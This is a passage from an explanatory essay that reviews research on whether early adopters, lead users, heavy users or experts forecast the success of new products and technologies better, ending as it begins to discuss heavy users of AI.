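| 50–67% | 34% | −0.7 (not significant) |
| Over 67% | 22% | −2.6 |

Anderson and colleagues call customers in the bottom two rows harbingers. If total sales stayed the same but harbingers' share of them rose from 25% to 50%, the product's chance of success fell by about 31%. It fell by 56% when the researchers grouped customers only by products they had bought at least three times. Someone who tries a strange drink once may just be curious, but someone who keeps buying it probably has unusual tastes.

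But the label "harbinger" seems too broad. In the earlier batch, 61% of products flopped, so a customer who picked new products at random would, on average, land in the 50–67% group. That group's result also wasn't statistically significant by itself. The strong evidence is for the 22% of customers who did worse than chance.

Knowing who bought a product helped only moderately in predicting whether it would succeed. For products held back to test the forecasts, predicting that every product would fail was right 54% of the time. Using total early sales raised accuracy to 55%, and separating those sales by buyer group raised it to 61%. A retailer couldn't have matched this at the time, because the model learned from products whose three-year results weren't in yet. The researchers couldn't avoid this because they had only two years of individual purchase data, but a company with longer records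 could.

Harbingers also bought more of the existing products that few other people bought. Customers in the worst group bought 12% more "very niche" items, which together account for 0.1% of units sold, than those in the best group. Purchases by fans of very niche items also predicted failure, and combining this measure with customers' records of buying flops predicted it better than either alone. Anderson and colleagues think harbingers have tastes that the rest of the market doesn't share, though they can't say where those tastes come from. They contrast harbingers with von Hippel's lead users, whose needs do spread.

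Simester, Tucker and Yang (2019), in *The Surprising Breadth of Harbingers of Failure*, found the same pattern among zip codes. They used purchases at a mass-merchandise chain to identify zip codes where households tended to buy products that failed. At a clothing retailer, residents of those zip codes also bought items that other households were less likely to buy. They donated to congressional candidates who were less likely to win than the ones their neighbors supported, and their houses gained value more slowly.

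The researchers followed households that moved and found little sign that neighbors copy each other. According to WARC, a marketing publication, people tended to move from one harbinger zip code to another, with little evidence that they became more like their new neighbors. Simester told Intagliata, in *Certain Zip Codes Pick Losers*, that harbingers also write fewer and shorter product reviews. A company that relies on reviews would hear less from them.

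These studies are good evidence against applying the indicator claim to every early buyer. The harbingers weren't asked for forecasts, so the results have no bearing on the accuracy claim. It's not clear how far the results apply to technology. Christophe Van den Bulte, a marketing scholar, told MIT News that it was still an open question how well the 2015 result carries over to other kinds of products. Early owners of a telephone or a computer make it more useful to later owners, who have more people to call or more software to run, while early buyers of a new shampoo have no such effect. A technology could therefore still spread even if its first owners were unusual.

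### Why early adopters mislead

Geoffrey Moore argues in *Crossing the Chasm* (1991) that the first buyers of a new technology are enthusiasts who like it for its own sake and visionaries who want a big advantage over their rivals. Both will put up with missing features and frequent breakdowns. Mainstream customers want a reliable product that comes with support and has already proved itself with people like them. A visionary's recommendation doesn't reassure them much, so a product can sell quickly at first and then stall in what Moore calls the chasm.

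Sales histories partly support the idea of a chasm between early and mainstream buyers. Goodwin and colleagues cite two studies that found that sales of many products grew quickly, fell sharply for several years and then recovered. The chasm is one possible cause, but so are recessions and customers who delay buying because they expect a better version soon. Rogers rejected the chasm, arguing that willingness to adopt varies smoothly across people, with no sharp breaks between adopter categories.

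Even without the sharp break Moore describes, early buyers can be a poor guide to later ones if the two groups want different things. But the chasm also gives the makers of a stalled product an excuse. They can always say that the mainstream will come round, and it may take years to find out whether they are right.

People also forget the technologies that failed. The 5,301 failures in the convenience-store data stayed in the shops for an average of 85 weeks. Anyone who visited the same shops a few years later would have seen only the successes, and might have concluded that early buyers had been good at spotting them. Goodwin and colleagues point out that forecasters who use older products as a guide have the same problem, because only successful products have a sales history long enough to fit a curve to. A forecast based on colour television and video recorders will suggest that a new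 device should spread as they did.

Researchers have often assumed that innovations ought to spread. Rogers called this the pro-innovation bias and thought it was widespread in his own field. Organisations that wanted an innovation to spread often paid for the research, and successful innovations left records that were easy to study. Researchers therefore tended to ask why some people were slow to adopt an innovation, and seldom asked whether those people were right not to.

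In his doctoral research in the 1950s, Rogers scored Iowa farmers on how readily they adopted new practices that agricultural experts at the state university had recommended, including weed sprays and chemical fertilisers. One farmer refused all the chemicals because he thought they were killing songbirds and earthworms, so Rogers gave him the lowest score and classed him as a "laggard". Decades later, Rogers pointed out that the same man would count as a pioneer of organic farming. The study used the experts' opinion about where farming should go to decide who was ahead, so its early adopters were almost certain to look like good guides.

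### Personal computers and 3D printers

Early enthusiasts correctly expected personal computers to become common. In January 1975 the cover of *Popular Electronics* featured the Altair 8800, a computer that readers could order as a kit for about $400. It had no keyboard or screen, and its owners entered programs by flipping switches. Two months later hobbyists near Stanford started the Homebrew Computer Club, where Steve Wozniak showed the design that became the first Apple computer. Many members believed that ordinary people would one day own computers. The US Census Bureau found a computer in 8% of American households in 1984 and in 51% by 2000.

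This took 25 years. In this case early adoption was a good sign that personal computers would spread, but the hobbyists' own behaviour was a poor guide to how most people would use them. The hobbyists soldered circuit boards and wrote their own programs. Most later owners did neither, and bought finished machines for word processing, games and, eventually, the web. VisiCalc, the first spreadsheet program for personal computers, came out in 1979 and gave accountants and managers a reason to buy an Apple II even if they had no interest in computers.

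People often contrast the hobbyists with Ken Olsen, the head of the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation, who said in 1977 that there was no reason for anyone to have a computer at home. Olsen later explained that he meant a central computer that would run the house. Even if he had meant personal computers, one famous mistake by an expert is weak evidence that early adopters predict better than experts, because people don't quote the hobbyists' wrong predictions or the experts' right ones from the same years.

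Thirty years after Homebrew, 3D printing looked similar. In 2005 Adrian Bowyer, an engineer at the University of Bath, started the RepRap project to build a cheap printer that could make many of its own parts, and hobbyists around the world improved the design. MakerBot, a Brooklyn company that grew out of this community, began selling kits in 2009. By 2012 it was common to read that every home would soon have a 3D printer and that families would print spare parts, toys and kitchenware as needed.

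Home 3D printing has remained a hobby. Stratasys, a maker of industrial 3D printers, bought MakerBot in 2013 for about $400 million in shares. Two years later MakerBot closed its shops and laid off staff, and a rival, 3D Systems, stopped making its home printer. Home printers have since become much cheaper and easier to use, and plenty of people enjoy them. But the technology did better in uses the enthusiasts weren't focused on, such as factory production of prototypes, hearing-aid shells and moulds for clear dental braces.

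Experts didn't do much better here. Stratasys had been in the 3D printing business for more than twenty years when it bought MakerBot. In 2014 the research firm Gartner tried to calm the excitement by predicting that mainstream consumer use was five to ten years away, but even that was too soon.

At the equivalent stage, personal computers and 3D printers would have been hard to tell apart by looking only at their enthusiasts. Both had clubs, kits, falling prices and young companies run by devoted users. The difference was whether people outside those clubs had a regular use for the machine. By 1979 an accountant who disliked computers could save hours a week with a spreadsheet. A household seldom needs a small plastic part, and when it does, ordering one is usually easier than designing and printing it. In 2013, a forecaster could have looked for people who used a 3D printer every week but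 had no interest in 3D printing. There were some in dental laboratories, but very few at home.

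## Users and experts asked how a new product will do

Before a product goes on sale, a company has no buyers to study, so it asks people whether they would buy the product or whether they think it will succeed. People answering the first question predict their own behaviour, which researchers add up to forecast the market, while people answering the second predict what everyone else will do. Companies have mostly asked the first question, but the claim that early adopters and heavy users predict better than experts is about the second, because predicting where a technology is going means predicting what other people will do.

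### Will you buy one?

By the late 1950s, the US Census Bureau regularly asked households whether they planned to buy a car or an appliance. These surveys predicted sales poorly, largely because people who say they have no plans to buy do much of the buying. Juster (1966), in *Consumer Buying Intentions and Purchase Probability*, proposed asking people for the probability that they would buy.

In July 1964 the Bureau interviewed a random sample of about 800 households a few days after they had answered the usual questions about their plans. This time interviewers asked how likely it was that someone in the family would buy a car within 6, 12 and 24 months. Respondents chose from a card with eleven points, which market researchers now call the Juster scale. On it, 0 meant "no chance, almost no chance" (1 in 100), 5 meant "fairly good possibility" (5 in 10), and 10 meant "certain, practically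 certain" (99 in 100). Six months later interviewers went back to find out who had bought a car.

The forecast is the average of the answers. Suppose that out of 100 people, 70 choose 0, 20 choose 3 and 10 choose 8. If 0 counts as no chance, the forecast is 14 purchases, with 6 from the people who chose 3 and 8 from those who chose 8. A survey of buying plans would probably count the people who chose 8 and miss those who chose 3.

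Juster found that households' stated probabilities of buying a car explained about twice as much of the variation in purchases between households as their plans did. Of the 300 households that said they had no intention of buying a car within a year, 32 bought one within six months, accounting for almost half of all the purchases. Among these 300, 4% of the 180 that put their chance of buying at zero for all three periods bought a car, compared with 20% of the other 120. Every respondent who had answered "don't know" about their plans was willing to give a probability.

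The average of the households' answers was less accurate as a forecast of total sales. On average, households gave a 12% chance of buying a car in the next six months, but 17% bought one, even though a strike that autumn had made new cars scarce. A pilot survey of 192 households in a Detroit suburb had also come out too low, with an average chance of 17% when 22% bought. The wording on the card also affected the answers. In the pilot, only the midpoint had a number ("50-50"), and answers bunched there. The bunching disappeared once every point had a number.

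For a really new product, the hardest problem is deciding what chance of buying an answer of 0 represents. Juster also asked how likely households were to buy six appliances, including dishwashers and air conditioners, and 88% of the answers for the next twelve months were 0. If a 0 counts as no chance, the answers imply that households would buy in 4.6% of cases. If it counts as a 2.5% chance, the forecast rises to 6.9%. Actual purchases over the first six months, doubled to cover a year, came to about 5.2%. With an unfamiliar product, nearly everyone may choose 0, and the forecast then depends mostly on the researcher's guess about the chance a 0 represents.

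A forecast made this way can be good even if nobody in the sample knows anything about the market, since each person only has to know their own intentions. It can also be far too high or far too low. Pharmaceutical Executive's *Putting Predictive Market Research to the Test* (2009) attributes two famous misses in the drug industry to forecasts based on people's stated interest. Exubera, a diabetes treatment that the industry expected to be a triumph, failed within two years of its launch, while Lipitor was expected to do reasonably well and became the best-selling drug of all time. Two memorable cases can't show how often such forecasts fail, though.

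### Experts against the public

The most direct test of whether experts forecast a new product better than its potential users is Faulkner and Corkindale's *Are experts better than potential users in predicting the uptake*. In the month before a new type of charity lottery closed, they surveyed several groups, including experts and members of the public. They used the Juster scale to ask respondents how likely they were to take part and, more unusually, how likely they thought the lottery was to succeed. They later compared the answers with the result.

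The scale predicted poorly, and the experts were no more accurate than the public. Faulkner and Corkindale had expected the scale to have some trouble, because it tends to predict too many sales in markets where people switch between several similar products, as they do with lotteries. They concluded that when a product is already available, watching what a sample of relevant consumers do gives a better forecast than asking them what they might do.

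This is only weak evidence about experts in general. None of the people surveyed had direct knowledge of an equivalent lottery, so the experts may have lacked the experience that would have made them useful. Everyone was also forecasting the same event, and if a lottery sells badly, the most pessimistic group will look the most accurate whether or not its members understood lotteries. A study would need many products, including some that did well, to separate judgement from general optimism or pessimism. And because the study compared experts with ordinary members of the public, it doesn't show how heavy lottery players would have done.

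Ozer (2009), in *The roles of product lead-users and product experts in new product evaluation*, comes closer to addressing the accuracy claim. Ozer compared lead users' evaluations with those of product experts and tracked them over time to check their accuracy. The two groups differed in accuracy, and Ozer concluded that companies could make such evaluations significantly more accurate. Ozer doesn't say in the abstract which group was more accurate, so the finding can't be counted as evidence for either side.

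Lead users and product experts plausibly make different mistakes. A lead user knows from experience how badly people in their position need a solution. A product expert knows how the product compares with its rivals, and perhaps what it costs to make. A company could benefit from averaging their forecasts, but only if one group guesses too high and the other too low. Suppose a product will sell 10,000 units. If lead users expect 16,000 and experts expect 7,000, the average of 11,500 is closer than either forecast. If the experts instead expect 12,000, the average is 14,000, and the company would have done better to listen to the experts alone.

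Lead users can be more useful to a company than experts without being better forecasters. *Clockspeed effectiveness of lead users and product experts* analysed a survey of 421 European manufacturers and found that working with either group was associated with faster product development, and that the difference was larger for lead users. But faster development isn't evidence of better forecasting, because a company can quickly finish a product that nobody wants.

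### Why enthusiasts misjudge other people

People tend to assume others would make the same choices they would. In a 1977 experiment, the psychologists Lee Ross, David Greene and Pamela House asked students to walk around campus wearing a sandwich board that read "Eat at Joe's". Students who agreed estimated that 62% of other students would too, while those who refused estimated that only 33% would.

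Using your own choice to predict other people's can be reasonable. The psychologist Robyn Dawes later pointed out that people who know nothing else about a population should treat their own choice as a sample of one. If every possible share of students agreeing seemed equally likely beforehand, a student's own "yes" should raise their best estimate of that share from 50% to 67%, and a "no" should lower it to 33%. The students' estimates were close to both figures.

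But early adopters can't reason like this about the product they have adopted, because they weren't randomly chosen. Someone who pays $1,000 for a device in its first week already knows that most people didn't. Their enthusiasm led them to buy it, so it is very little evidence about people who didn't. Asking around may not help much either, because enthusiasts often know other enthusiasts, and ten friends who love a device are much weaker evidence than ten strangers who do. The convenience-store customers who kept buying products that flopped would have forecast badly if they had relied on their own tastes.

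Heavy users also know more about the product than the people whose behaviour they are predicting, and extra knowledge can make a prediction worse. In one economics experiment, a group of people guessed the earnings of several companies from a report. Other participants then traded assets whose value depended only on the average guess. Traders who had seen the companies' real earnings still let that knowledge influence their prices. Economists call this effect the curse of knowledge.

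In 1999 Pamela Hinds found a similar "curse of expertise" when people predicted how quickly beginners would learn. In her first study, people with different levels of experience predicted how long novices would need for tasks on a mobile phone, such as saving and erasing a voicemail message. The more expert they were, the more they underestimated the time, according to OpenSesame, an online training company. In her second study, Hinds varied how much expertise people had in a Lego task, and those with more again made worse predictions. Because she varied expertise herself, this study is stronger evidence than the first that expertise caused the errors.

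The experts failed to see how hard each step of the phone tasks would be for someone new. They hadn't forgotten what the tasks involved, since they broke them down into as many steps as beginners did. Hinds tried asking them to recall when they were learning and giving them a list of common beginner problems, but neither helped. She suggested that people with intermediate experience might be the best judges of novices. If so, the heaviest users of a product are the wrong people to ask how easily others will learn it.

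Forsyth and Burt (2006), in *The effect that rounding to prototypical values has on expected duration estimation*, report average predictions of 18.5 minutes for the phone task and 10.7 minutes for the Lego task. They also note that people usually round estimates of short tasks to a multiple of five minutes, which is a reason to treat such averages with caution. Someone who thinks a task takes seven minutes will say five or ten, so rounding alone can make the estimate too low or too high.

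The common habit of underestimating how long things take doesn't explain much of the experts' error on tasks this short, and it wouldn't explain why the error grew with expertise. Forsyth and Burt reviewed 35 published comparisons of estimated and actual times and found that people had underestimated in 25 of them. For tasks that took less than an hour, however, people had underestimated in only 10 of 18 comparisons.

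*The “curse of knowledge” when predicting others’ knowledge* (2023) casts doubt on the usual explanation for the curse, that experts rely too heavily on what they know themselves. Learning did make people worse at judging what others knew, but reducing their reliance on their own knowledge did not improve their judgements. The researchers concluded that people lacked useful clues about what others knew. This fits the failure of Hinds's remedies, at least the one that asked experts to recall their own learning, which gave them no new information about anybody else. An expert who wants to know how long beginners need would probably do better to watch a few of them.

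Beginners make the opposite mistake. Billeter, Kalra and Loewenstein (2011) found, in *Underpredicting Learning after Initial Experience with a Product*, that people who have just tried a product that takes skill to use, such as a computer or a piece of sports equipment, expect to learn more slowly than they do. Beginners don't realize how quickly practice makes slow, deliberate effort almost automatic. Experienced users will therefore tell a company that its product is easier to learn than it is, while people who have just tried it will say it is harder. The beginners' mistake can directly reduce sales, because someone who expects to struggle for months may never buy a product they could have learned in a week.

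### When lead users fill the test group

A company can end up with a lead user's view of the market without asking anyone for a forecast. Before a launch, companies often have a representative sample of people try a prototype and use their reactions to predict sales. Media companies often release unfinished versions to the public instead, and the people who choose to try them may include an unusually high share of lead users.

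Mütterlein, Kunz and Baier (2019), in *Effects of lead-usership on the acceptance of media innovations*, had lead users and other people test a prototype of an augmented reality app, which overlays digital images on a phone's camera view. They then measured acceptance with a questionnaire based on a standard model, which explains people's intention to use a technology by factors such as how useful and easy to use they find it. Lead users differed substantially from the others in how strongly they intended to use the app and in how much each factor affected that intention.

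The difference in intention can distort a sales forecast even if everyone answers honestly. Suppose lead users make up 10% of a market, and 60% of them intend to use an app, compared with 20% of everyone else. Across the whole market, 24% of people intend to use it. If half the people who download the test version are lead users, the company will measure 40%.

If the company knows who the lead users are and how common they are in the market, it can correct for having too many of them among its testers by weighting each group's answers to match its share of the market. Differences in what the two groups care about are harder to deal with. If ease of use matters a lot to ordinary people and very little to lead users, a company that relies on its testers may spend its last months before launch adding features when it should be making the app simpler. Weighting also can't correct for the ordinary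 users in a public test having chosen to join it. They may be keener than ordinary people who never heard of the test, and the company has no answers from those people to weight.

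## Practitioners, scholars and trained forecasters compared

Faulkner and Corkindale's lottery study compared experts with the public on only one product, which is too few to separate good judgement from luck. Behavioural scientists have made bigger comparisons by running an experiment, withholding the results, and asking different kinds of people to predict them. Everyone answers the same questions, and nobody waits years for the outcome. None of these experiments is about a new technology, but they test the idea behind the accuracy claim, that people who work close to something forecast it better than people who study it.

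### People who do the work

DellaVigna and Pope (2017), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, paid nearly 10,000 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, to press the "a" and "b" keys in turn for ten minutes, scoring a point for each "a" followed by a "b". The instructions came in 18 versions with different motives, such as a bonus, a donation to charity or a comparison with other workers. Forecasters saw the average scores for three versions and predicted the other 15. They included 208 academics in economics and psychology, several hundred students, and 762 Mechanical Turk workers, who count as practitioners here because they do this kind of job themselves.

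The academics came closer to the actual scores, which were normally around 1,900 points. The average academic missed by about 170 points per forecast, and the average worker by 272. The workers mostly guessed too low, perhaps because the survey's sliders started near the low end, but they were just as good as the academics at judging which versions would motivate people more. When DellaVigna and Pope averaged each group's forecasts, the workers' ranking of the 15 versions had a correlation of 0.95 with the true ranking, compared with 0.83 for the academics.

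DellaVigna and Pope also tested hands-on experience by randomly assigning some workers to do the key-pressing task before forecasting and others to do an unrelated job. Those who had done the task missed by 24 points more, although the academics had expected the experience to help. Ten minutes of key-pressing is very little experience, so this isn't strong evidence about heavy users. Academics who had used Mechanical Turk in their research were also no more accurate than those who hadn't, and neither citations nor having published on the topic of a particular version made a difference. Full professors did slightly worse than assistant professors.

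Practitioners did much better in *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2020), which collected 126 trials by two American "nudge units", teams that test nudges for government agencies. A nudge is a small change in how an organisation presents a choice, such as a simpler letter, that leaves people free to choose as before. The trials covered 23 million people, and the average nudge raised the share who did what the agency wanted by 1.4 percentage points. The average in similar trials published in academic journals was 8.7 points. Before releasing these results, DellaVigna and Linos asked 237 people, recruited through email lists and Twitter, to guess both averages.

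| Forecasters | Number | Median guess for the nudge units' trials |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers who had never run a field experiment | 86 | 5.0 points |
| Researchers who had run at least five | 42 | 3.5 points |
| Nudge-unit staff | 28 | 1.95 points |
| Actual result | | 1.4 points |

The staff were less accurate about the journals, guessing 3.3 points when the median for all forecasters was 6. DellaVigna and Linos think that each group extrapolated from the trials it saw most often. Nudge-unit staff see their own trials whether or not they work. Academics mostly read about trials that worked, because by DellaVigna and Linos's estimate a journal trial without a significant result was only a tenth as likely to be written up and published as one with. Correcting for this lowers the journal average to about 3.2 points, almost exactly what the staff had guessed, so the staff may have been right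 about the nudges' actual effect. In the 2022 version of the study, DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap between the journal and nudge-unit averages to selective publication.

The staff were therefore accurate because they had seen the failures as well as the successes, not because they were close to the work. However, only 28 of them took part, and they had volunteered. Bowen (2022), in *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists*, reanalysed people's forecasts for individual trials. Those who had run the most trials overestimated by 1.4 points less than novices, a gap that could be due to chance, and their forecasts were still 2.2 points too high. There is also little sign that experience helps people identify the most effective nudges. Across 14 individual nudges, the forecasts were only loosely related to the results, and about equally so for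 experienced and inexperienced forecasters.

Another group of practitioners did very badly in a study that Bowen rescored. These 90 people from behavioural science companies predicted how much 53 nudges would increase visits to an American gym chain. On average they expected 2.5 extra visits a week, but the true figure was about one every six weeks, so their estimate was about 15 times too high. They overestimated the effect of every nudge. A lack of feedback may explain this. Nudge units compare each group that gets a letter with a group that doesn't, while a consultant who rarely sees such a comparison can credit a campaign for a rise in attendance that happens every January.

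Someone who uses a technology all day quickly learns whether it works for them, but gets almost no feedback about whether other people will adopt it. They also have no record of the people who tried it and gave up.

### Starting from what usually happens

*Megastudy shows that reminders boost vaccination but adding free rides does not* (Milkman, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest of these experiments, which involved 3.66 million patients of the American pharmacy chain CVS. In autumn 2022 Milkman and colleagues sent most of the patients one of eight sets of text messages encouraging a Covid-19 booster, and sent the rest nothing. One set also offered a free return trip to the pharmacy by taxi app. They then showed the messages to 199 members of the public and 163 behavioural scientists with PhDs, told them that 5.3% of the patients who got no message had a booster within 30 days,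 and asked them to predict the share for each set.

| | Reminder only | Reminder and free ride |
|---|---|---|
| Public, median forecast | 17.5% | 25.4% |
| Behavioural scientists, median forecast | 8.7% | 11.9% |
| Actual result | About 6% | About 6% |

The scientists estimated the messages' effects more accurately than the public did, but their estimates were still 2 to 7 times too high, compared with 6 to 21 times for the public. Both groups expected the free ride to work best, but it added nothing. The scientists' forecasts for the eight messages correlated only weakly with the results (0.24), and the public's did not correlate at all. The mistake mattered because the White House had arranged a similar free-ride scheme in 2021 without evaluating it.

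Milkman and colleagues suggest that forecasters ignored the low base rate, the share of people who get vaccinated without a reminder. The scientists expected reminders to add about 3 percentage points, in line with recent studies in which they had added up to 4. But in those studies, more than 10% of people got vaccinated without a message. An earlier trial at Walmart, *A 680,000-person megastudy of nudges to encourage vaccination in pharmacies* (2022), found that reminders raised flu vaccination by 2.0 points, or 6.8%, which implies that about 29% of customers would have had the jab anyway. At CVS, only 5% of patients got vaccinated without a message, and the messages added about half as much as Walmart's.

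In *Politicizing mask-wearing*, 1,034 academics, practitioners and lay people predicted how seven messages would affect Americans' willingness to wear masks. The academics and practitioners were more accurate than the lay people, but all three groups overestimated the effects.

Bowen compared these experts' forecasts with a baseline forecast of "no effect". The baseline was much more accurate in the gym study, the nudge-unit trials and the Walmart study, for which 24 professors and graduate students made predictions. In the Walmart study, the average squared error was 64 for the scientists and 5 for the baseline. In the key-pressing study, economists did no better than a straight line drawn between the three scores they had seen. Psychologists who predicted which of 44 published findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the experiments got a Brier score of 0.31, worse than the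 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% every time. They gave the average finding a 54% chance of holding up, but only about a third did.

Still, a prediction of "no effect" can't help a health department choose which message to send. Bowen also points out that researchers tend to run experiments when the answer isn't obvious, so these were hard questions. But the errors were all in the same direction, because behavioural scientists overestimated how well behavioural science works. People who have built their working lives around a new tool may overestimate it in the same way.

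### Why averaging helps

In the key-pressing study, the average of the 208 academics' forecasts was more accurate than 96% of the academics. Individual academics missed by 169 points on average, and the averaged forecast missed by 93. Most of the gain came from the first few people, as the average of five randomly chosen academics missed by 114 points and the average of 20 missed by 99.

The reason is arithmetic. Write *f* for each forecast, *m* for the mean of the forecasts and *y* for the outcome. Then

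average of (*f* − *y*)² = (*m* − *y*)² + average of (*f* − *m*)²

The average squared error of individual forecasts equals the squared error of the mean forecast plus the variance of the forecasts. Variance can't be negative, so the mean forecast's squared error is never larger than the individual average, and the gap grows as forecasters disagree more.

If a reminder raises vaccination by 2 points and three people predict 1, 2 and 6, their squared errors are 1, 0 and 16, an average of 5.7. Their mean forecast is 3, with a squared error of 1, so averaging the forecasts removes more than four-fifths of the error. If all three were 4 points more optimistic and predicted 5, 6 and 10, their squared errors would average 29.7, and their mean forecast of 7 would have a squared error of 25. Averaging would still remove 4.7, but that would be only about a sixth of the error.

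Averaging therefore cancels errors that differ from person to person and leaves the errors people share. In the Walmart study, the scientists' average forecast was an increase of 4.5 points, but the actual increase was 2.1. They missed by 2.4 points, slightly more than if they had predicted no effect. A survey of a thousand enthusiasts about the technology they love has the same weakness. If they are all optimistic for the same reason, their average will look precise but be too optimistic.

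Individual forecasters can also beat the mean forecast on any single question. In a typical version of the key-pressing task, 37% of academics did so. They were rarely the same people from one version to the next, so following whoever had just been right wouldn't have worked well.

### Political experts and superforecasters

The psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting experts' predictions about world politics in the 1980s. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he asked 284 people who made their living by commenting or advising on political and economic trends to put probabilities on events one to five years ahead. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues write in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* that experts struggled to beat educated people from other fields on the experts' own subjects, and to beat simple extrapolation of base rates.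 They also complain that reviewers exaggerated the result, which did not show that experts are no better than chimpanzees throwing darts.

How the experts thought mattered more to their accuracy than what they knew. Tetlock borrowed Isaiah Berlin's distinction between hedgehogs, who know one big thing, and foxes, who know many small things. Hedgehogs confidently explained events with a single grand idea, and they forecast worse than foxes. They were especially bad at long-range forecasts in their own specialty, where they had plenty of knowledge to defend the idea with. The experts journalists called most often also tended to be less accurate. Pundits have little incentive to be accurate, because audiences like a clear story and almost nobody checks the forecasts later.

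The tournaments that produced superforecasters changed the incentives by scoring every forecast. From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, had university teams compete to forecast hundreds of questions, such as whether a country would leave the euro by a given date. Most questions were settled within months. Barbara Mellers and Tetlock's Good Judgment Project recruited thousands of volunteers and won. In its experiments, about an hour of training, which included how to look up base rates and average different estimates, improved volunteers' accuracy, and so did working in teams.

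The project's superforecasters kept their lead as a group in the following year. If they had just been lucky, their scores should have fallen back towards the average. Tetlock later reported that about 70% of them remained superforecasters from one year to the next. Some luck was evidently involved, but most of the difference was skill.

Similarly, DellaVigna and Pope found on a smaller scale that a short record of accuracy predicted a forecaster's performance better than academic rank or citations did. They picked the most promising fifth of the Mechanical Turk workers, largely by how accurately each had forecast one of the versions. The average forecast of 20 such workers missed by 81 points on the remaining versions, compared with 101 for 20 academics.

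Money by itself seems to matter less. DellaVigna and Pope offered one group of workers up to $5 each for accurate forecasts, which was worth much more than the small chance of $100 that other workers had. The larger incentive made no difference. The tournaments offered scores, rankings, teammates and constant feedback together, so it's hard to say how much each contributed.

Volunteer forecasters who relied on the news did about as well as intelligence analysts with access to secret information when both groups used prediction markets, which is impressive for amateurs. In a 2022 review, Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin showed that the often-repeated 30% advantage of superforecasters over the analysts came partly from how the two sides' forecasts were combined. The analysts traded on an internal prediction market, while the volunteers' forecasts were combined with a statistical formula that gave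 more weight to the best forecasters.

### When subject knowledge pays

The tournaments provided little evidence about forecasts decades ahead, where subject knowledge might matter more. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock and colleagues had asked small groups which countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years, and in 1997 they also asked which borders would change. They could score the answers once the last 25-year period ended in 2022.

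| Average Brier score, all periods | Specialists | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Border changes and secessions | 0.097 | 0.092 |

The nuclear specialists did clearly better than the other forecasters, who were themselves well educated about world politics. The specialists also beat the no-change baseline over 10 and 25 years. When they gave a country more than a 50% chance of getting nuclear weapons, they were wrong 23% of the time, against 45% for the others. Tetlock and colleagues had suspected that specialists would exaggerate the danger because that would make their work look important. Specialists in border conflicts had no advantage.

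One plausible reason for the difference is that building a bomb takes years and leaves traces a specialist can recognize, such as reactors and enrichment plants, whereas borders can move after a sudden war. But the evidence is thin. Only 13 people took part in 1988, four of them nuclear specialists, and 34 in 1997. They spent about a minute on each country. Only three countries on the list became declared nuclear powers, and two of these, India and Pakistan, held their tests within weeks of each other, so someone who was right about three countries would look like an excellent forecaster of nuclear proliferation.

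Rare events make scoring even harder. In 1997 the nuclear specialists gave on average an 11% chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 25 years, and the others gave 18%. Nobody did, so the specialists scored better. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that the specialists would have scored worse if there had been a nuclear war. One outcome can't show which group had the better estimate, and the same problem applies to forecasts of a single technological breakthrough.

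### Forecasts of technology, scored afterwards

Experts have also forecast technology, with mixed results. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition* (2021), Jing Meng and colleagues compared experts' earlier forecasts of the cost of energy technologies such as solar panels with actual costs in 2019. They also made forecasts with simple models that extend past trends, for instance by assuming that costs fall by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. The models did better. Their ranges, which should have included the true cost nine times out of ten, included it much more often than the experts' ranges did. But nearly all the experts and models were too pessimistic, and most technologies became cheaper than either had predicted.

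A broader review by Shannon Fye and colleagues (2013), *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, scored old forecasts made with many methods. Forecasts were more accurate when they were shorter-range or based on quantitative methods such as trend extrapolation, and they were about as likely to be too early as too late. But the things experts predicted were the most likely to happen eventually, while quantitative methods were better for predicting when. Sapunov's prediction about programmers, which was right about the direction and vague about dates, fits this pattern.

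Steady trends can be very useful for forecasting. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by 2000. When Richard Albright checked the list in 2002, about 80% of the predictions about computers and communication had come true, compared with fewer than half in every other field. Albright attributed this to decades of steady improvement in the underlying components.

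In MacRae's *Forecasting the Decline of Superseded Technologies* (2018), 250 British managers with forecasting experience predicted how fast old technologies would disappear as new ones replaced them. Their pooled forecasts were about as good as those of the best diffusion models. Managers who saw the past data as a table beat all the diffusion models, while those who saw the same data as a graph did worse. Over short periods, though, a straight line through the last three data points was at least as accurate as any other method.

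### Does the skill carry over?

Critics of superforecasting argue that skill at political questions may not help with a fast-changing technology. They have a point about forecasters' habits. Most political changes that forecasters are asked about, such as a government falling or a treaty ending, don't happen by the deadline, so a forecaster who starts from "no change" and moves away from it reluctantly will score well. The same habit would have produced forecasts of solar panel prices that were too high year after year. For a fast-moving technology, the trend may be a better starting point than the base rate.

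Feedback on long-range technology forecasts is also harder to get. The tournaments settled hundreds of questions within months, so forecasters found out quickly when they were overconfident. Someone who forecasts how a technology will change society in 2040 can't check the forecast until then. Forecasters can get some practice on nearer questions, such as next year's price or sales, but being good at these may not make them good at distant ones.

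Some of the skill should still transfer to technology. Looking up how similar cases turned out, averaging independent estimates and giving numbers that others can score are not specific to politics. The energy and computing forecasts suggest that these methods also work for technology when forecasters start from the trend. However, none of the studies above compared superforecasters with specialists on a fast-changing technology. The non-specialists in the nuclear study were generalists who had not been selected for accuracy. Superforecasters and specialists have since answered the same questions about AI in the 2022 existential risk tournament and the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel.

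## What heavy AI users know and what they misjudge

In April 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, argued that using AI all day makes someone a much better judge of where it is going. He wrote on X that people's understanding of AI was splitting in two, depending on which models they used and what they used them for. Studies of nudges and national borders can't show whether he is right about heavy use.

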